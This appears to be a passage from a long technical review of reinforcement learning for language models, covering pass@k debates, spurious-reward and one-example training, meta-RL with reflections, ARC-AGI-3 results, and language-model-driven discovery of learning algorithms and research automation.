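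The parameters also had to change less, which left the model better able to learn other tasks. When a model trained on mathematics with ordinary RL was then trained to check claims, its score on the new task fell to about 0% and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with Fast-Slow Training learned to check claims almost as well as an untrained copy. In a longer test, the task changed every 200 updates. After the switch from checking claims to predicting program outputs, Fast-Slow Training raised the score by 21.3 percentage points within the 200 updates, while ordinary RL never raised it by more than 2.6.

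## 2025 and 2026: whether reward training finds new solutions or faster learners

The 13-parameter experiment suggests that a language model can already do most of what RL seems to teach it. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether this is always true. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, more of it will not take a model beyond the limits set by pretraining. Even if RL adds little knowledge, it might still make a model better at working out unfamiliar tasks.

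### Counting success over many attempts

An ordinary test score can't settle the argument. If a model's success rate rises from 16% to 40%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may be solving the same ones more often. Researchers tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the expected value is

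pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. The table gives the average over both problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL has more than doubled the score with one attempt per problem, but halved it with 256, because the original model almost always solves B at least once in that many attempts. This drop can happen even if no update penalises a correct answer to B. With eight attempts per problem, 85% of the groups for B contain no success, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, the updates for A strengthen one way of reasoning at the expense of others, which may include the one B needs.

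### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with RL-trained versions of the same models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL-trained versions were better at k = 1, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

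Large values of k also give a model more chances to be right by luck. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and at least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of them. The check on AIME was much smaller. The base model had soundly reasoned solutions to five of six problems, and the RL-trained model to four of six. The programming results are more convincing, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

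In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disputed the mathematics results. They counted an attempt as a success only if another language model judged both its reasoning and its answer correct. By this measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even at large k. Some of the correct mathematics answers that base models reached only after many attempts were therefore probably guesses.

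Yue and colleagues also found that the RL-trained model's solutions were among the kinds of text the base model was most likely to write, although they tested this on only two problems. Six RL algorithms did about equally well. On new problems of the same type, the RL-trained models' pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. A better algorithm could therefore raise scores a great deal just by making a model reliably solve problems it can already solve occasionally.

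By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, so it had learned ways of reasoning that were new to it. But R1 was itself trained to reason with RL, on a much larger network, and the comparison doesn't show whether R1's methods came from that RL or from its pretraining.

### Longer training and harder tasks

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Their paper, *ProRL*, reports that pass@1 rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed in every attempt.

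To keep the long training run stable, *ProRL* added a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, and from time to time replaced that copy with the latest version. Yue and colleagues had tried a similar penalty without replacing the reference, and pass@128 fell. *ProRL*'s gains at large k were greatest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests, the trained model did no better than the original at large k, or did worse, so *ProRL* partly confirms the earlier finding.

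It is hard to prove that an ability is new when nobody knows exactly what was in a model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function does, then used RL to train it to apply one function to the result of another. The model could then solve longer chains than it had been trained on. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. The skill combines ones the model already had, but it can still count as new, since most new mathematics also combines known methods.

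*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also controlled pretraining, using artificial reasoning problems. RL raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability. This helps to explain why the other experiments disagree. If a model has already seen a lot of mathematics, RL on more standard math problems adds little to the range of problems it can solve, but a model that is weak at logic puzzles can gain a lot from training on them.

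*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) describes the main obstacle. The problems that most require new ways of reasoning are also the ones on which every attempt fails, so they provide no signal to learn from. A curriculum tries to get around this by putting the problems in a useful order. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.016% chance of containing a success. If practice on easier problems raises the model's success rate to 1%, that chance rises to 15%, and RL can begin to work. The original model could also have found the solution, but only with an impractical number of attempts.

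The claim that RL can't go beyond the base model is therefore too strong. It fits short training on familiar kinds of problems much better than long training on well-chosen ones. It also comes from experiments with a few closely related algorithms. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* points out that PPO and GRPO are only a small part of RL, and that hardly anyone has tried methods based on learned values, such as DQN, on language models.

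### One problem, and rewards at random

Two other experiments from 2025 show how much RL can seem to teach a model while providing almost no information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on about 1,200 problems produced almost the same average.

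Training on one problem about a sail raised the MATH500 score by 38 percentage points, mostly because the model learned to put answers in the expected format. About 9 points remained after accounting for this, which is still a lot for one problem. Since that problem doesn't contain the methods for solving 500 others, the experiment suggests that RL can encourage a general habit, such as working carefully through a calculation, without teaching much mathematics.

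Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) went further in *Spurious Rewards*, giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right.

| What the reward was for | Gain on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The commonest answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

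Random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right. However, GRPO limits how far each update can change the probability of a token, and Shao and colleagues found that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics models tend to write short computer programs as part of their reasoning, even when they can't run them, and their solutions that include programs are more accurate. During RL, the share of these solutions rose from 65% to over 90%, even with meaningless rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit, gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

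The benchmark was also a poor choice for this model, because many of the problems were evidently in its pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards led to steady improvement.

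These experiments show that a higher score on one familiar test, from one family of models, is weak evidence that RL has taught anything. They don't show that rewards are unimportant. A random reward is an easy control to add, and it can help show how much of an improvement comes from the training procedure itself. The experiments also slightly weaken the case against RL, because models that had already seen the test problems are poorly suited to testing whether RL can teach something new.

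### What the frontier results of 2026 add

The best models of 2026 have solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work Buckmaster had done with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

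More results followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

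Systems built from language models can therefore find solutions that no person had written down, but it is unclear how much RL contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in the same month as the Navier–Stokes proof, credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a full training recipe. To isolate RL's contribution, someone would have to run a copy of the model from before RL with the same agents, tools and 88 hours, which nobody outside the company can do.

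A search by 10,000 agents also resembles a pass@k test with a very large k, in which a proof checker identifies success. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models overtook RL-trained ones at large k, so the scale of the search isn't in itself evidence that RL was responsible for the result. The comparison is inexact because agents that build on one another's results aren't making independent attempts.

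RL could have been essential even if it only made the model more reliable. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. A test of single steps would show a modest improvement in an existing ability, but a proof that was impractical on most budgets would now take a few tries. Real agents can also notice and correct mistakes, and RL can strengthen that habit. For long problems, it therefore matters less whether RL creates abilities or makes them reliable.

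### Training a language model to use its failures

Pass@k measures success over independent attempts, but a person who fails at a puzzle learns something for the next attempt. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used RL to teach a language model to learn from its earlier attempts too. Their method, LaMer, applies the idea behind RL² to a pretrained model.

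During training, the model gets up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then starts again from the same position. Its parameters stay fixed between attempts, so it can improve only by reading the record of earlier attempts and its own reflections. Ordinary RL would judge each action by the rewards in the same attempt. LaMer also counts the rewards of later ones:

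G(n, t) = g(n, t) + λ g(n+1, 0) + λ² g(n+2, 0) + …

Here g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, and g(n+1, 0) is the reward of the whole next attempt. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later attempts. With λ = 0.6 and a reward of 1 for success, a win on the third attempt adds 0.6 to the value of the actions in the second attempt and 0.36 to those in the first. The model also receives reward for writing the reflection that came before the win.

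λ determines whether exploration is worthwhile. Suppose a cautious strategy has a 40% chance of success on every attempt and gains no information from failure. An exploratory strategy has only a 20% chance on its first attempt, but that attempt yields enough information to raise the chance to 80% afterwards. With λ = 0.6, the exploratory strategy is worth 0.63 and the cautious one 0.60. With λ = 0.3, the cautious strategy is better, by 0.48 to 0.40. Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6 worked best in two of their environments, while 0.9 helped in Minesweeper, where the player has to uncover hidden information.

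The table compares LaMer with the best of four ordinary RL methods, all used to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It shows how often each trained model succeeded on the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Task | Ordinary RL, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Ordinary RL, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
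| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On the first attempt, LaMer did worse than the model trained by ordinary RL in Minesweeper and Webshop, as one would expect if it uses that attempt partly to gather information. By the second attempt, it was ahead on all three tasks. Extra attempts hardly helped the ordinary RL model, which had settled into a narrower range of behaviour. Without RL, the model's success rate within three attempts was at most 13%, even when researchers prompted it to reflect on its failures.

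What the model learned also transferred a little beyond its training tasks. When Jiang and colleagues added boxes or mines to make the games harder, LaMer stayed ahead. In another test, they trained it on four kinds of household task in a text-based world, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, then tested it on two new kinds. It succeeded in 81.0% of tasks involving cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and in 50.2% of tasks involving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

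The model did better on all three tasks when it read only its reflections than when it also read the full record, and it reached 80.5% in Minesweeper with reflections alone. A short account of what went wrong was apparently easier to use than a long transcript.

Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update, so LaMer's advantage didn't come from more experience. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because its attempts at a task have to happen one after another. The results are small-scale but encouraging evidence that RL can produce a faster learner. The new tasks closely resembled the old ones, and people had designed the cycle of attempt, reflection and retry that RL taught the model to use well.

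### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests fast learning on games the player has never seen. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions at each step. It isn't given the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to find out what the shapes are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

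The test scores efficiency by comparing the number of actions the agent took on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. To score 100%, an agent must complete every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline. An agent that takes 400 actions to finish a level that people finish in 40 loses most of the credit for that level. An RL agent that starts with random play would therefore score close to zero even if it eventually mastered every game.

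The best model scored 0.51% at the launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%. The news site The Decoder reported that ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger reasoning, which included translating the games into algebra. The table continues from there with scores from Faisal and ARC Prize's pages.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
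|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had given Claude Fable 5.2 a slightly lower score of 79% on the standard setup. The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the setup but lists the adapted scores for the Gemini and GPT-6.2 models.

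According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to this surrounding software, or harness. The harness clearly matters, but it didn't give the model any knowledge of the games. It let the model keep its own conclusions, which people can do without special software. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, while the adapted one is probably a better guide to how fast the model can learn.

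Some other harnesses do supply a strategy. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, and use the program to plan its moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95% without changing its parameters. The 95% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and because public games are easier to prepare for. Even so, the model was evidently capable of far more than it had originally achieved.

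EMPA, the 2021 agent that learned simple games about as fast as people, used much the same strategy, but its designers had to write the language it used to describe the rules. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the rules and state of each game. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Training can therefore produce a learner with a broad enough prior to match people at unfamiliar games, which was still an open question in 2021. But GPT-6 Astra had trained on an enormous amount of human writing before the test, and OpenAI has not said how much RL on games or puzzles contributed.

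The score also doesn't count the reasoning between actions, just as Atari 100k doesn't count imagined steps. For GPT-6 Astra, more reasoning reduced the total cost. On the standard setup, it scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning and 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest level, because it solved the games in fewer actions. But even the cheapest of these runs cost thousands of dollars, for games that people find easy.

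Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the symbolic models impressive but asked how robust the ability was, and expected trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The games suit a language model in two ways. They are turn-based, so the model can think for any length of time before moving, and their rules are compact enough to write down. A robot learning to handle wet cloth has limited time to think, and the rules governing the cloth are much harder to write down.

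### When the session ends

A model that works out a game in this way doesn't change its parameters, so its discoveries are lost once its context and notes are gone. It keeps its general skill at exploring, which training has put into the parameters. Suppose it needs 300 actions to discover the rules and another 100 to play the game. Ten sessions without a shared memory take 4,000 actions, while a player who remembers the rules from the first session needs 1,300.

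Files can preserve some of them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics processor. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files so that it can continue after its context fills up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours, without training on the test games. But a file holds only what the model has put into words, and the model has to find and read it again each time. A person who practises a game gets faster at it without consulting notes.

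A model can now learn the rules of a new game in fewer actions than most people, but to make that learning permanent, developers have to train on the sessions. Frieder's system records the exact text the model produced and the probability it gave to each token, so that people can later use the sessions for distillation or for RL on stored experience. One competition entry switched to RL-trained parameters after six hours of play. Training on sessions still relies on the slow updates that in-context learning avoids, and it can overwrite older skills.

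## 2024 to 2026: language models that design learning algorithms

When a language model writes a learning algorithm as a program, the program remains after the session ends, whereas any game rules the model worked out during the session are lost. Lehman suggested having language models write such programs as an alternative to DiscoRL's outer loop, and researchers had begun to try this in 2024.

### Propose, run, score, revise

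In the basic loop, a language model writes a learning algorithm as code. A computer runs the code to train a network, then tests the network and scores it. The language model uses this score and the scores of earlier algorithms to write a new one.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, applied this loop to preference optimisation. This is a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, where a person has marked one of the two as better. Common methods minimise a loss that depends on

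ρ = log [π(better) / π_ref(better)] − log [π(worse) / π_ref(worse)]

Here π is the probability that the chatbot gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves the probability of the worse one, ρ is log 4, or about 1.39. The best-known method, DPO, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a fixed scale. With β = 1, the loss in this example falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

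Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for better loss functions. The prompt began with several existing functions and their scores. If a proposed function failed quick tests, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Otherwise, the program used the function to train a chatbot with seven billion parameters and gave GPT-4 the chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 also grades the answers. The search covered about 100 functions.

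In a smaller experiment on image recognition, GPT-4 built on its earlier results rather than just listing losses from the literature. It first suggested a standard loss with softened labels and adjusted the settings of that loss. It then tried a squared-error loss, which did better, and finally combined the two ideas for another large improvement.

The function that Lu and colleagues singled out, DiscoPOP, mixes DPO's loss with an exponential one:

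f = (1 − σ(βρ/τ)) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) × exp(−βρ)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ sets how abruptly it rises. At the start of training, ρ is 0 for every pair, and with τ = 0.05 the loss is then 0.85, compared with 0.79 at βρ = −0.1 and 0.87 at βρ = 0.1. The first updates therefore have the side effect of pushing the chatbot slightly towards the worse answers. A person is unlikely to have designed this on purpose, but the loop selects losses by their scores, whether or not anyone understands them.

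The evidence that DiscoPOP is better is modest. It scored 7.916 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO, but the gap between two chatbots trained with DPO was larger. On a second test, DiscoPOP's answers beat GPT-4's 13.2% of the time, compared with 11.2% for DPO and 10.7% for the function that scored highest in the search (7.978). Each percentage has a standard error of about one point, and Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP after seeing such results. DiscoPOP also isn't strictly an RL algorithm, since the chatbot learns from a fixed collection of answers and not from its own attempts.

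### Rewriting a program or adjusting a network

Each trial gives DiscoRL's outer loop a gradient for every parameter of its meta-network, but that gradient covers only 20 updates, and the search stays within the form that people gave the rule. Program code has no such gradient because it changes in discrete steps, so a language model relies on its training data to propose sensible changes. However, it can add new components, such as a world model, and the programs it writes can be scored on an agent's entire training.

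*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) addressed the same problem as DiscoPOP, but with a numerical search instead of a language model. It adjusted the parameters of a family of loss functions using simulated robots, then transferred the result to language models. The paper suggests that the two approaches could work together, with a language model writing one part of the algorithm and a numerical search adjusting another.

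Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a more general version of the loop, for designing algorithms of many kinds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. The system produced new results in mathematics. An update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that Google DeepMind had deployed the system's algorithms across critical parts of the company's computing infrastructure.

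AlphaEvolve still depends on people to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, describes how they also write a problem statement and an initial program, usually a naive one. Experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Designers of RL rewards face much the same work, because a search will exploit any omission in the score.

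### Which kind of search works best?

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compared several ways of discovering the same parts of an RL algorithm. These parts included PPO's drift function, which penalises moving too far from the old policy, and the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes. The study also included Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the update rule from 2020.

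The method that needed the most computation trained a neural network to do the job, usually by evolution. Distillation then trained a second network, of the same size or smaller, to imitate the first. Symbolic distillation looked for a short formula that imitated the first network. The last method put OpenAI's o3-mini in a loop like DiscoPOP's, starting from a hand-designed algorithm. The researchers ran the searches on a simulated four-legged robot or on simplified Atari games, then tested the results on other robots and games.

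| Part of the algorithm | Result of the language model's search |
|---|---|
| PPO's drift function | Worst on the tasks used in the search, best on new tasks |
| A simple optimiser | Best on both |
| An optimiser with many inputs | Failed |
| The same optimiser, starting from a better algorithm and compared with a network that had a memory | Better than the network on new tasks, but almost the same as its starting point |
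| LPG's update rule | Not tested, for lack of a suitable starting algorithm |

Searches by language models typically test tens of algorithms, whereas the search that found the Lion optimiser by altering formulas at random tested 30,000 in a single run. Distillation requires no further environment steps once the network it imitates has been trained. Distilling into a second network of the same size often helped a little on new tasks. Symbolic distillation usually brought no improvement and failed when there were many inputs.

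The language model's drift functions succeeded on new tasks because they stayed close to PPO's, and an algorithm that hardly differs from PPO should work almost anywhere PPO does. When the optimiser had many inputs, o3-mini couldn't make good use of them even though the prompt explained each one, and many of its programs crashed. A network trained by evolution did much better with many inputs.

The count of trials also leaves out the experience used to tune the learning rate for the language model's optimisers, which the researchers did separately for each environment, including the new ones. They also ran each search only once. o3-mini dates from early 2025, so newer models may handle complicated inputs better, but the study gives good reason to expect a language model to be most efficient when it has a strong algorithm to improve.

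### Telling the model to avoid known methods

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (March 2026), Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson tried to steer language models away from familiar algorithms. In their prompts they forbade policy gradients, actor–critic methods and temporal-difference learning, which ruled out REINFORCE, PPO and DQN. In the opening prompt they also forbade imitation learning and the cross-entropy method, which plans by sampling many sequences of actions, keeping the best and sampling again near them.

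Their search kept a population of complete learning rules. In 65% of cases, the language model rewrote one major component of an existing rule, guided by its scores, training measurements and error messages. In the other 35%, it combined two rules. To avoid combining near-copies, the search chose the second rule with the help of this score:

S = αF + (1 − α)d

F is the rule's performance and d is how much its code differs from the first rule's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, a near-copy with a performance of 0.6 and a difference of 0.1 scores 0.35. A weaker but quite different rule, with 0.5 for both, scores 0.50 and is more likely to be chosen. Searches that used only one criterion reached best performances of about 0.50 and 0.56, while those that used both reached between 0.65 and 0.69.

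Sygkounas and colleagues scored each rule by training 25 agents with it, five on each of five control tasks. Each search ran for ten generations of at least 24 new rules, so it trained at least 6,000 agents. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs. If the agents trained for as many environment steps on each task as those in the final tests, each rule took 20 million steps and a whole search took at least 4.8 billion.

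GPT-5.2 produced the two best rules. The rules from Claude 4.5 Opus reached a performance of only 0.37 to 0.47, so the researchers didn't test them further.

The first of GPT-5.2's rules, CG-FPD, learns a world model. At each update, it samples sequences of actions close to what the policy would do, simulates them in the model and scores them by predicted reward and the chance of the rollout continuing. After refining the sequences, it averages their first actions, with weights

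wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ/τ)

Here Sᵢ is the score of sequence i, and τ determines how strongly the average favours high scores. With τ = 1, two sequences with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The policy then learns to imitate this average.

The second rule, DF-CWP-CP, also learns a world model but traces the predicted reward back through it to adjust the policy directly, as PILCO did. It gives less weight to predictions estimated to be unreliable. It also favours actions that have a clear effect on the predicted outcome, which gives the agent something to learn from when rewards are rare.

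The table compares both with the best of four standard algorithms: PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC (an actor–critic method popular in robotics). Higher scores are better.

| Task | Used in the search? | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 (three tied) | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
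| Acrobot | Yes | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 (three tied) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | No | −2.05 (SAC) | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Both rules clearly learn, and their Swimmer scores are impressive, but Swimmer is the only one of the five new tasks where either beat the best standard algorithm. In Walker2d, SAC scored almost three times as high. The scores are also each agent's best during training, after the researchers had tuned the rules' internal settings. Many agents reached a high score and then lost it. Adding an estimate of long-term value to CG-FPD made its results more consistent but lowered its best scores, for example from 241.2 to 194.7 in LunarLander.

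The search didn't select for sample efficiency either. A rule received the same credit whether its agent reached a given score early or late in training, as long as it did so within the training budget.

The ban also did not produce a fundamentally new way of learning. CG-FPD uses the cross-entropy method, which the opening prompt had forbidden, and one version of its full name includes "Cross-Entropy". It trains the policy to imitate plans from a world model, much as EfficientZero V2 does. Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms, and attribute this to both the search space and the limits of the language model. Each search took at least 4.8 billion steps. If training normally takes a million steps per task, even a rule that needed no experience would have to be used on at least 4,800 tasks to save that many steps.

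### Choosing which experiments to run

Much of that cost comes from testing poor ideas. A researcher with good judgement can skip many of them, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well language models do this. It uses eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data, training language models and predicting human preferences. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

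Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments. Two or more attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard of comparison. A model's efficiency is then

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where C is the computing time needed to reach a score s, and s is the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert ends on a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, M is 2.

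Claude Opus 5.5 had an average M of 2.3, so it typically needed less than half of the expert's computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between problems. Its runs cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was presumably salary. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

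This could greatly reduce the number of steps needed to search for learning algorithms. In the earlier example, a search used 10 billion steps to save 150 million on each later task. If experts had chosen its experiments, and a model could choose them 2.3 times more efficiently, the search would take about 4.3 billion steps, and the savings would exceed the steps used after 29 tasks instead of 67.

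The quality of the final solutions has improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 solutions with the published literature. Most tuned a known method or combined several. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned known methods, 72% combined them, and 8% changed an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for a new idea to improve results.

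TasteVal's problems suit an automated researcher because each comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. Those experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This is a serious weakness in RL, where two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently.

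TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, which may matter most. Anthropic built a separate test, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers would agree with that choice only an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so this kind of judgement is hard to score.

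### Research outside a benchmark

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still didn't meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Those two models have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

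In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This bias does little harm in the loops described above, which compare algorithms by their results in training runs. It would matter in a project where the model also had to judge whether a line of research was promising.

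An AI company could see benefits that these tests miss, because it can use thousands of agents on its own code. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, and links this help to a faster release schedule.

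This is a broad definition. AI might do a large part of the work without making progress faster than before, for instance if improvements are also getting harder to find. More frequent releases don't prove that progress is faster either, since a company can release smaller improvements more often.

### How much of this is RL discovering RL?

In DiscoRL's search, an older RL algorithm supplied the signal that changed the rule. The language models in these searches got most of their ideas from people. GPT-5.2's training data covered world models, planning and the cross-entropy method before the model combined them, and o3-mini started from PPO or another published algorithm. The language models' parameters stayed fixed throughout. The search improved a collection of programs by selecting among them and including scores in the prompt.

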